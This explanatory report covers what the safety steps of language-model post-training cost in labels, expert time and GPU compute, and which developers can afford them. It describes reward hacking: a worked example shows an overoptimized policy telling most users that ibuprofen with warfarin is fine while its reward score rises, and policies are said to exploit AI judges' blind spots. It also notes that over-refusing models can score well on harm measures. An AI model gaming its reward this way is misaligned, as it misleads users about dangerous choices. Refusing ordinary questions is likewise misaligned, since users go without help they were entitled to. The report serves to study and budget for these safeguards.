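# What safety steps in post-training cost in data and compute, and who can afford them

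## The safety steps in post-training and what each one uses up

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters using an enormous body of text until its predictions are good. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model behaves, including whether it answers a question or just continues the text, how blunt it is, and what it refuses to do.

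*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), reproduces two outputs that show the difference. Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been pretrained, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then a jumble of web text about executive orders, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

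Post-training can also make a model worse in ways its developer does not notice. Four safeguards against this are ensembles of reward models, pessimistic training, held-out test sets and red-team sets. They use up labels (human or AI judgements of responses), expert time, and compute, both during training and each time someone uses the model. Following one prompt through the whole process helps show why anyone would pay for them.

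### One prompt, from pretraining to product

A user might ask a model, "My grandmother takes warfarin. Can she have ibuprofen for her knee?" Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. A model that has only been pretrained might respond with three more questions like this one, because health forum pages list questions that way.

The developer starts with demonstrations. Someone who knows the subject writes a good answer, which tells the user not to take the combination without asking her doctor or pharmacist, because it can cause bleeding and they may suggest another painkiller. The model then trains on thousands of such prompts and answers until it imitates them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, points out that good written answers are slow and expensive to collect,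 and that it is hard to define safety or tone with a single correct response. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better.

So the developer collects comparisons. The model produces two answers to the warfarin question. Answer A warns about bleeding and mentions the pharmacist, while answer B says ibuprofen is a common painkiller and advises following the instructions on the packet. A labeller picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the labeller's choice make up one comparison.

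Comparisons train the reward model, which is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score r. The link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry formula, from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual verdicts as probable as possible. The formula also assumes that all labellers share one set of preferences, which Liu and colleagues note is not true.

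In the last step the language model, now called the policy, practises. It draws many answers to the warfarin question, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No labeller takes part, and that is the economic appeal of the method, because a fixed stock of comparisons can score any number of new responses. The policy trains to make the following quantity as large as possible:

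average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the model trained on demonstrations, with the distance measured by KL divergence in nats. The divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. If the starting model gives a particular answer one time in a hundred and the policy always gives it, the divergence is 4.6 nats, the natural logarithm of 100. The number β sets the size of the penalty per nat. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes the penalty as what economists call an adjustment cost.

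### When the score rises and the answers get worse

The penalty is there because the reward model only estimates what people want, and training pushes the policy toward outputs that the reward model scores too highly. The score then keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the starting model answers the warfarin question in three ways. It gives a vague answer 69% of the time, with a reward model score of 1 and a true quality of 1. It gives a careful answer 30% of the time, with a score and true quality of 2. The other 1% of the time, it gives a long, warm, confident answer that says ibuprofen is fine. That answer has a true quality of −2, but the reward model gives it a 3 because length and confidence usually went with good answers in the comparisons, and labellers almost never saw this one.

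The objective above has an exact solution: each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Lowering β, which means optimizing harder, gives these results:

| Penalty weight β | Distance from start (nats) | Share of breezy answers | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1% | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 5% | 1.61 | 1.38 |
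| 0.5 | 0.68 | 16% | 1.96 | 1.17 |
| 0.25 | 2.64 | 64% | 2.62 | −0.56 |

A little optimization helps, since careful answers replace vague ones. After that, the two right-hand columns diverge. By the bottom row, the model tells nearly two thirds of users that ibuprofen is fine, yet a developer watching only the score would see steady progress. Gans derives a more general result, that if the reward mixes true quality with a spurious feature, a weaker penalty can let the spurious feature dominate. In real systems, according to Liu and colleagues, this often produces repetitive, wordy or overblown text that scores well but that people dislike.

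Testing the reward model on more comparisons of the same kind would not have caught this. Only about one in fifty pairs of answers drawn from the starting model includes a breezy one, so a reward model that misjudged every such pair would still look nearly perfect.

The problem also occurs in best-of-n sampling, where the developer leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score. The breezy answer gets the highest score whenever it is drawn, and 64 draws include it 47% of the time.

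### The four safeguards

An ensemble replaces the single reward model with several and combines their scores, most simply by averaging. If three reward models gave the breezy answer 3, 0.4 and −0.4, the average would be 1, well below the careful answer's 2. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. They can all train on the same comparisons, so an ensemble mainly requires extra compute to train each model and to have every model score every response the policy generates.

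Pessimism lowers a reward model's score when that score is uncertain. Liu and colleagues give the adjusted score as r − λs, where r is the original score, s measures uncertainty and λ sets the degree of caution. With λ at 1 and an uncertainty of 1.5, the breezy answer drops from 3 to 1.5 and loses to the careful one, provided the careful answer's score has little uncertainty. If s is measured by disagreement within an ensemble, pessimism takes as much compute as the ensemble, whereas estimating s from a single reward model takes little extra. Either way, the developer needs trial runs to choose λ and some labels to judge those runs.

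A held-out set is labelled data kept out of training and used only for testing, so it uses up labels that the reward model could otherwise learn from. Old comparisons are not enough, as the breezy answer illustrates, so part of the set has to be new judgements of what the trained policy now writes.

A red-team set is a collection of attempts to make the model misbehave. For the warfarin prompt, a user might insist that the doctor has already agreed and demand the highest possible dose. Expert time is the scarce resource, because people have to invent the attacks and someone competent has to judge whether the response was dangerous. Programs that generate attacks replace some of that time with compute.

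### What still depends on a learned reward in 2026

Developers have changed parts of the pipeline described above since it took its standard form in 2022. For mathematics and programming, they now mostly do without a reward model trained on preferences. Instead, a checker compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests, and the reward is usually 1 or 0. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes reasoning training that uses these pass-or-fail rewards and removes the KL penalty to speed up improvement.

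No simple checker exists for the warfarin question. Liu and colleagues point out more generally that checkable rewards cover a narrow kind of quality and do not directly express helpfulness, safety or tone. Most of the safety behaviour that this pipeline is meant to instil is therefore trained with rewards that depend on the judgement of a person or a model.

Open-weight developers handle that part in different ways. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trained mainly on checkable rewards and added human-feedback training afterwards. Its successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), combines the two for the Super model, sending each response to either a checker or a reward model. NVIDIA also trained a separate chat specialist, mainly on human feedback, including newly collected comparisons, and passed its behaviour on to the final model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) similarly uses a reward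 model trained on preference pairs for whatever a checker cannot settle. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) makes its human-feedback stage cheaper by reusing existing comparison datasets and adding synthetic safety data.

Many developers now use a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about a response before grading it. *GLM-5* combines generative reward models with fixed rules and conventional scoring models, on the grounds that conventional models give steadier signals and train efficiently but are easier for the policy to exploit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional reward models and has the policy itself grade responses, using data built around rubrics and only a small set of human annotations.

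A rubric is a list of criteria for a given prompt, such as "mentions the bleeding risk" and "refers the user to a pharmacist", and the reward can be a weighted sum of the scores on the criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes it from a constitution, a set of written principles that applies to every prompt. Both reduce the need for labels but use more computing. *PaperGym* (2026) notes that rubric rewards take several calls to an AI judge for each response and that the policy can still exploit the judge's blind spots. *AgentOmnia* (2026) names this kind of reward computation as a primary bottleneck on training speed. There is therefore still reason to use the safeguards, and at least one can be applied directly to AI judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trains a policy against an ensemble of them and uses their disagreement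 as part of the signal.

### Costs that stay put and costs that grow

A developer has to budget separately for costs that rise for different reasons. The price of a comparison or an expert hour hardly depends on the model's size. These costs are fixed for a given release, but each new version needs fresh judgements of its responses. Computing costs rise with the size of the reward model and with the length and number of the responses scored.

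The number of responses to score can get large. The main reinforcement-learning stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super used batches of 8,192 responses, 16 to a prompt, and NVIDIA took the model produced after 120 updates, or about 980,000 responses. Checkers scored some of these, but if reward models had scored them all, each model added to an ensemble would have had to process every response. Responses could be up to 80,000 tokens (word fragments) long at first and 128,000 later.

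Some steps use more compute as traffic grows. Best-of-n selects among answers on every use, and Gans describes training against a reward as a way to do that selection only once. Best-of-16 draws 15 extra answers per prompt, so by a rough calculation it draws as many extra answers over about 65,000 prompts as that entire training stage. Training also uses compute to update the model's parameters, so the true break-even point comes later. A service with millions of users would still reach it quickly. A team whose tool receives 200 questions a day would need about eleven months to reach even 65,000, and might sensibly never train the policy against a reward.

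### Three developers to measure against

This report uses three hypothetical developers to show who could afford each safeguard. Their budgets are assumptions, not figures from real organisations.

The small team has 50,000 dollars for everything. It adapts a model that someone else pretrained, rents its computing and serves a modest number of users. The open-weight project has 2 million dollars for post-training and publishes the resulting parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. It therefore cannot rely on a safeguard that must run with every use. The large laboratory has 100 million dollars or more, serves its model itself and can spread a one-off cost over a very large number of conversations.

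Lambert recalls that in the years after ChatGPT's release many open groups could not afford data budgets of 100,000 to 1 million dollars. The bottom of that range is twice the small team's total budget. The three differ most in the share of their budgets that fixed costs take up. A red-team exercise costing 20,000 dollars would take 40% of the small team's budget, 1% of the open-weight project's and at most 0.02% of the laboratory's.

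## What a label, an expert hour and a GPU hour cost

Budgeting for these safeguards requires four prices: a comparison made by a non-expert, an hour of an expert's time, a label from an AI model, and an hour on a rented GPU, the kind of chip used to train and run language models. Researchers and market indices provide usable figures for all except expert time.

### An ordinary comparison

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023), estimates that one human comparison costs 67 cents. The figure comes from the list price of Google Cloud's annotation service, about 11 cents per 50 words for classification tasks, not from an actual payment. It assumes that an annotator reads a Reddit post and two summaries of it, which average 304 words in total. By the same formula, comparing two 500-word answers would cost about 2.20 dollars. The calculation leaves out the cost of training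 annotators.

The price researchers have paid per label depends mostly on how long the judgement takes. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers labelled 5,000 short TikTok comments for 416 dollars, or 8 cents each. At their wage of 9 pounds (12 dollars) an hour, that covers about 25 seconds per comment, and a five-minute judgement would cost a dollar. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of open reward models, estimates 10 to 70 cents per pair of responses. Its annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. Some of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay, so a team without volunteers would probably spend more.

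Having several people label the same item reduces label noise but multiplies the price. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowdworkers labelled each item for a combined 41 pence.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) give the highest recent estimate, 1.30 to 1.55 dollars, in *Human or Synthetic?*. They divided what an earlier team spent on crowdworkers for a 2022 red-team collection, at least 60,000 dollars, by the number of conversations. Those workers held whole conversations with a model, which takes longer than choosing between two finished answers, so this figure is also a stand-in.

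A dollar per comparison is a reasonable working price. It is in the upper half of the range because model answers take longer to read than TikTok comments and most of these figures exclude the cost of recruiting and managing annotators.

### An expert hour

Expert prices are much harder to find. Zhu and Kang assume 100 dollars per high-quality item in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, without citing a source. Nathan Lambert writes in his Interconnects post *Futures of the data foundry business model* that basic written instructions are fairly cheap, while a scientific report is extremely expensive.

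The budgets in later sections therefore assume 100 dollars an hour, with a range of 50 to 200. At 100 dollars an hour, a pharmacist who needs five minutes to compare two answers to the warfarin question would cost about 8 dollars per comparison. If the pharmacist spent an hour writing a difficult question and checking a reference answer, that item would cost the 100 dollars that Zhu and Kang assume.

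### An AI label

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents at GPT-4's 2023 prices. That pays for judging each pair of responses twice, in opposite orders, because AI judges tend to favour a response because of its position. The smallest model they tested chose the same position both times in 56% of pairs, and the largest did so in 18%.

Labels have since become cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues paid about 1 cent per comparison for chatbot conversations and 2 cents for summaries, including the cost of generating the text. Nearly all of the money went on judging. For the conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts and responses for 16 dollars, and a larger open-weight model judged about 106,000 pairs for 1,053 dollars. The larger model voted 32 times on each pair, so each vote cost about 0.03 cents.

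Labels from a stronger AI judge can cost more than human labels. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* puts a label from GPT-5.2 Pro at about 36 cents, which is more than a label from one crowdworker cost in the same study. A label from a self-hosted model cost at most a quarter of a cent. For a developer who uses an open-weight judge, one cent per label is a reasonable working estimate.

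### A GPU hour

The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rented for 2.95 dollars an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Advertised prices run higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October the median advertised price was 3.53 dollars, while completed rentals averaged 2.74 on one index. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price from 3.85 to 4.50 dollars in October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

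Newer chips cost more, and their prices change quickly. The B200 cost 9.52 dollars an hour in late November, and the H200 rose 14.7% in one week to 6.88 dollars. A small team can instead rent an older A100, which Mills (2026) lists at 1.35 dollars in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*.

*Balancing the Budget* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a chip that rented for 1.75 dollars. It updated only a small set of added parameters. At this report's working prices, labels for that many examples would cost 10,000 dollars from people or 100 dollars from an AI model.

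| Item | Working price (dollars) | Range (dollars) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human comparison | 1.00 | 0.10–1.55 | *Skywork-Reward-V2*; Banerjee and colleagues |
| Expert hour | 100 | 50–200 | Assumption |
| Expert comparison (five minutes) | 8 | 4–17 | Follows from the hourly rate |
| AI label | 0.01 | 0.001–0.36 | Banerjee and colleagues; *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*; *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
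| H100 GPU hour | 3.00 | 2.70–4.50 | EconoTimes; TMTPost |

### What the price per label leaves out

At a dollar each, 10,000 comparisons should cost 10,000 dollars, but a developer that uses a specialist data vendor will probably pay much more. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a 2026 course on post-training, puts a typical contract at about 500,000 dollars. His textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a contract of that size as a smaller one. A 500,000-dollar contract would cost ten times the small team's total budget, a quarter of the open-weight project's and at most 0.5% of the large laboratory's.

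A developer can spend less than half a million dollars. Vendors often discount the first batches to attract customers, and crowdwork platforms accept jobs of a few hundred dollars, as the TikTok study shows. But Lambert says that vendors have a limited supply of workers and favour customers with large budgets or well-known names, so a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. A developer that uses a crowdwork platform instead has to write the instructions, choose the workers and check the results itself.

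The buyer also pays for labels it will never use. In the contract Lambert describes, data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks working out the instructions, and the buyer throws out much of the data that arrives in that time. If the buyer orders 500,000 comparisons at $1 each in six equal batches and discards the first two batches, each remaining comparison costs $1.50.

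Good labels can be wasted if the buyer isn't ready to use them. Lambert was at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, when it first bought human preference data for models it was training. The team's training process wasn't mature enough to turn the data into meaningful gains on its evaluations. The contract kept running, so in the last weeks annotators were still comparing responses from models the team had little confidence in. The team couldn't simply save the data for a later model, because comparisons work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one.

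According to Lambert, vendors' standard terms often forbid buyers to publish the data they buy. The open-weight project could therefore pay for comparisons and be unable to share them with people who want to check or extend its work.

Labeling in-house avoids using a vendor but takes time. The Skywork team had fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week, and the effort lasted about nine months. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would take between 33 and 50 weeks.

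The large laboratory can also collect comparisons from its own users. OpenAI occasionally shows a ChatGPT user two responses and asks which is better. These comparisons cost almost nothing to collect, but some users click without reading. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a statistical model that estimates how attentive each user is and uses the estimates to filter the comparisons. A service with 200 questions a day would collect too few comparisons for this to matter.

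### Do labels cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang estimate that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as the marginal training compute of leading models in 2024. They compared the total estimated revenues of labelling vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor with the cost of the final training runs of models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

These two totals cover different things. Vendor revenue includes a year of sales to every customer, so it can include data for evaluations, abandoned models and uses other than language models. The computing total excludes experiments and hardware purchases. Both differences inflate the ratio. But vendor revenue also excludes the pay of annotators whom laboratories employ directly, which lowers the ratio. The estimate is decent evidence that leading laboratories spent heavily on labels in 2024, but multiplying a developer's computing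 bill by three isn't a reliable way to set its data budget.

Zhu and Kang also give two individual cases. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, cost about 500,000 dollars in computing and trained on about 140,000 samples. MiniMax has not said what its data cost, but if people had produced every sample at 100 dollars each, the data would have cost 14 million dollars, or 28 times the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, cost 360 dollars in computing and used 600 annotations, which would cost 60,000 dollars at the same rate, or 167 times the computing.

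Both ratios rise and fall in direct proportion to the assumed price:

| Price per item (dollars) | MiniMax-M1 data cost (dollars) | Multiple of computing | SkyRL-SQL data cost (dollars) | Multiple of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14,000,000 | 28 | 60,000 | 167 |
| 10 | 1,400,000 | 2.8 | 6,000 | 17 |
| 1 | 140,000 | 0.28 | 600 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 1,400 | 0.003 | 6 | 0.02 |

Zhu and Kang note that data would cost more than computing even if their price per item were ten times too high. That holds in both cases, but for MiniMax-M1 the two costs are equal at $3.57 per item, so data would cost less than computing at a dollar. A dollar would be too low for these datasets, because writing a problem with a checkable answer takes much longer than judging a comparison. But a dollar is realistic for the comparisons that train a reward model. Labels therefore make up most of the cost when the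 developer needs experts, but not necessarily otherwise.

### AI labels in place of human ones

The obvious way to avoid these costs is to have a language model do the judging. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that synthetic data made post-training possible for teams that couldn't afford human data, and that it became reliable only with GPT-4-class models. Liu and colleagues describe the AI's judgment as a proxy for a human's, so its usefulness depends on how closely the two match and how the AI's biases affect the trained model.

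Lee and colleagues compared AI labels with human labels for safety training. They used conversations that Anthropic had collected, in which people had chosen the less harmful of two responses. They trained one reward model on the human choices and another on labels from PaLM 2, a Google model, then trained a policy against each. Human raters judged 88% of the responses from the policy trained with AI labels to be harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained with human labels and 64% for the starting model.

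That is a striking result for labels that cost a tenth as much, but raters judged only whether a response was harmful. A developer also wants helpful responses, and a policy that refuses too readily does well on the harm measure without providing them. For example, it could refuse to discuss any medicine, and the user with the warfarin question would never get the warning about bleeding.

The study also shows that a reward model's agreement with human judgments is a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. On harm, the reward model trained on AI labels matched fresh human judgments 69.7% of the time, against 72.1% for the one trained on human labels, yet its policy was safer. On helpfulness, the gap was wider, at 67.8% against 76.0%, but people preferred the two policies about equally.

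Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic labels at equal budgets. A thousand dollars bought 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones. They trained three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and at every shared budget the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data on helpfulness. Most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. Human comparisons became competitive on helpfulness only at 13,000 dollars, where they overtook the synthetic data for two of the three models, and they never caught up on summarization.

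These results favour AI labels for a small team, but the experiment didn't test safety, and its grader was an AI model, which may reward habits learned from another AI model. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, the grader agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives a less favourable picture of AI labels on their own. The team relabelled its human-verified comparisons in several ways and measured how often the new labels matched the originals:

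| Who labelled | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models guided by human labels | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with examples chosen to target the reward model's errors | 93% | 84% |

The original annotators had used AI tools themselves, which probably makes the combined methods look better than they are. Still, AI models alone did worst on subjective questions, and many judgements about safety and tone are subjective. The team also trained reward models over eight rounds, with and without human guidance. The benchmark score reached 83 with guidance but stayed below 75 without it.

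Other attempts to combine human and AI labels failed. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both together and got no improvement over human labels alone. Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between the two in several proportions, and the mixtures nearly always did worse than the better single source. The Skywork team may have succeeded because it used a small number of human labels to find and correct mistakes in a much larger number of AI labels, rather than just pooling them.

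That approach isn't cheap either. The Skywork team suggests how to spend 50,000 dollars, the small team's entire budget: 50,000 human labels at 50 cents each, 500,000 AI labels at 5 cents each, and several million further pairs at 1 cent each, which reward models would mostly check automatically. The human and AI labels alone would use up the budget, and the further pairs would add tens of thousands of dollars.

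AI judges are still weakest on expert questions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that AI models with search tools often do better than ordinary annotators on specialist material, so replacing a crowdworker with an AI judge may help there, but the judge may not match an expert such as a pharmacist. *MM-RLHF* (2025) found that GPT-4o was significantly worse than human experts at judging responses to images and video. Judges have improved since then, but a developer can't know whether its own judge is good enough without paying an expert to check a sample. At 8 dollars each, 200 checks would cost 1,600 dollars.

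### Reusing public comparisons

A developer can also download comparisons that someone else has paid for. Three collections show what is available:

| Collection | Size | Source of the labels | Licence limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (NVIDIA) | 18,000 comparisons in the version Banerjee and colleagues used | Human annotators following written guidelines | Commercial use allowed with attribution |
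| UltraFeedback | About 64,000 prompts with four responses each | GPT-4 | OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to build competing models |
| Tülu 3 mixture (Allen Institute for AI) | About 270,000 comparisons for the 8-billion-parameter model | Mostly AI models | Open licence, but text from other companies' models carries their terms |

The UltraFeedback figures come from *RLAIF vs RLHF*, a blog post by the labelling company OpenTrain. Licences can also restrict synthetic data that a team generates itself. Banerjee and colleagues generated their conversations from a public collection of invented personas whose licence forbids commercial use, so they plan to release their data under the same restriction.

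All three collections are about equally useful for training a reward model. The Skywork team trained one on each and averaged each model's scores over seven benchmarks. HelpSteer3 scored 68.2, UltraFeedback 68.8 and the Tülu 3 mixture 68.7. Pooling nearly every popular public set raised the score only to 68.9. The team's own 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on public comparisons that the team had filtered and corrected, scored 85.7.

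Human labels are not always high quality. Banerjee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments. Training on it made all three models worse. Reddit users reward jokes and early comments as well as helpful answers. Paid annotators also have biases. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user. AI judges also prefer long answers.

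Public data is weakest on safety. The Skywork team trained reward models on about 40 data collections, and the one trained on Anthropic's harmlessness and red-team comparisons had the lowest average score, 44.8. On one benchmark it did little better than chance. This is partly because the benchmarks mostly test helpfulness and correctness. Safety comparisons seem to work better as part of a mixture. A public mixture that included some scored 68.9, against 66.2 for a version without them.

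A small team can use these collections to train a first reward model for almost nothing. But none of them contains responses from the team's own model, so the team still has to pay for new judgements for its held-out set.

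## How many comparisons a reward model needs

In 2022, the best published guide to how many comparisons a developer should buy was a rough minimum of about 2,000. A formula from 2026 links the number of comparisons to the improvement they can support, and it implies that returns diminish very quickly.

### The 2022 experiments

Measuring overoptimization with human judges is expensive, because they have to judge new responses at every stage of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, optimized against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model to see where the proxy's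 score diverged from the "true" quality.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times made no difference. Larger proxies didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons, although Gao and colleagues mention that other experiments at OpenAI had suggested they would. Above the threshold, more data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the team found no simple law for the size of these effects.

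At a dollar each, 2,000 comparisons cost $2,000, which almost any developer can afford. It is harder to say how much the next 10,000 or the next million would help.

### A formula for the gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer this with a simplified model. They assume a huge pool of possible responses, whose true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. The developer buys M comparisons between pairs from the pool, chosen without knowing how good the responses are. A policy then uses those comparisons to pick a response to a new prompt, and may move at most K nats of KL divergence from the starting model. Its average gain in quality over the starting model obeys

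gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where log is the natural logarithm. The fraction p measures how far comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. If p is 0.01, one in a hundred of the responses that labellers have already compared is a possible answer to the next user's question.

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, the first of which depends on K. The starting model picks without regard to quality, so the expected quality of its pick is the pool's average. Because quality follows a bell curve, a policy K nats from the starting model can beat that average by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

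The second concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so picking one of those yields average quality. The policy can therefore do no better than picking the best of the 2pM relevant responses in the comparisons. The logarithm appears because the expected maximum of k draws from a bell curve rises no faster than σ√(2 log k). The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of falling back on an average response. A better reward model or training algorithm can't get around this limit, because it holds however the policy uses the comparisons.

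Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get reasonably close to the limit when there is enough data. With M comparisons, they compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking. A million comparisons are enough to rank about 1,400 responses. If the labels are noisy, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win still works but takes more data.

In practice, the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. It can increase by 2.3 nats when there are ten times as many comparisons, and by 0.7 when there are twice as many. A larger increase risks overoptimization, and a smaller one wastes some of the labels.

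### How well the formula fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which they trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The largest dataset had 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs each. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score.

With noiseless labels, a curve proportional to √(log M) plus a constant explained 97 to 99% of the variation in those peaks. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in M explained only 57%. Adding noise that reversed about a third of the labels lowered the √(log M) curve's figure to 95 or 96%. The formula also fit well even though the gold scores examined didn't quite follow a bell curve.

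The exact shape of the curve is less certain than these percentages suggest. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This hardly matters for a budget, since both curves flatten quickly. A more important limitation is that the fits concern the height of the peak, and the team used the gold model to find each peak. A real developer has no gold model and must pay for fresh judgements to find the peak. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human labels and with actual policy training to future work.

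### What 10,000 and a million comparisons buy

If p is 0.01, the formula and the working prices for labels give the following:

| Comparisons | KL budget supported (nats) | Upper limit on gain (multiples of σ) | AI labels (dollars) | Ordinary human labels (dollars) | Expert labels (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.47 | 10 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.26 | 100 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
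| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.90 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.45 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 8,000,000 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises the limit by about 37% and adds $990,000 to the cost of human labels. Labeling 10,000 comparisons would take a fifth of the small team's budget. Labeling a million would take half of the open-weight project's budget and at most 1% of the large laboratory's.

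These figures depend on p, which nobody has measured for a real model. If p were 0.1, the same hundredfold increase would raise the limit by 27%, and if it were 0.001, by 58%. The small team might also fall well short of its limit of 3.26, because with p at 0.01, a gain of this order is guaranteed to be achievable only with at least 80,000 comparisons.

A developer also should not copy these nat values into a training run. In best-of-n, 5.3 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 545 responses, and 9.9 nats to the best of about 54,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. It makes more sense to use a first batch of labels to find the best stopping point for one's own method, then extend it by a couple of nats each time the dataset grows tenfold.

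Common advice is to buy a lot of labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 100,000 to 500,000 comparison pairs and puts the price at $2 to $5 per pair, including all three annotators, for a total of $200,000 to $2.5 million. When p is 0.01, increasing the number of pairs from 100,000 to 500,000 raises the limit on the gain by 10%.

Reward models built on capable language models seem to need fewer comparisons. *RightDiff* (2026) starts from a pool of about 109,000 public comparisons but uses only 50,000 for the first stage of training and 5,000 for the second. *CDRRM* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge responses by them. The judge stopped improving after about 3,000 examples, and the rubric writer scored 85.6 with 1,000 examples and 86.0 with 12,000. But these scores only measure judging, and a better judge doesn't always produce a better policy.

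Very large reward models may keep improving with more comparisons than smaller ones can use. *WorldPM* (2025) used about 15 million comparisons taken from votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. As the data grew, a 72-billion-parameter model's prediction errors kept falling, while a 7-billion-parameter model's errors rose on some of the harder tests. Aouad and colleagues tested no models above 4 billion parameters, so a large laboratory might gain more from its millionth comparison than the table implies.

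For everyone else, quality probably matters more than quantity. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that all the public collections it tested, combined, did not outperform its own curated mixture, and concludes that simply accumulating more pairs isn't enough.

### Average quality and rare disasters

The formula describes average quality, which is a very poor guide to how often a model does something dangerous. Suppose a good answer to the warfarin question is worth 2 and a dangerous one −2. Cutting dangerous answers from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 raises the average by 0.0036, which no developer would notice. But if users asked a million such questions a day, that cut would prevent 900 of the 1,000 daily dangerous answers.

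Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can seem safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to look for such failures with fewer samples. It samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference, and can estimate a failure rate of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. A developer needs such measurements as well as a good average score.

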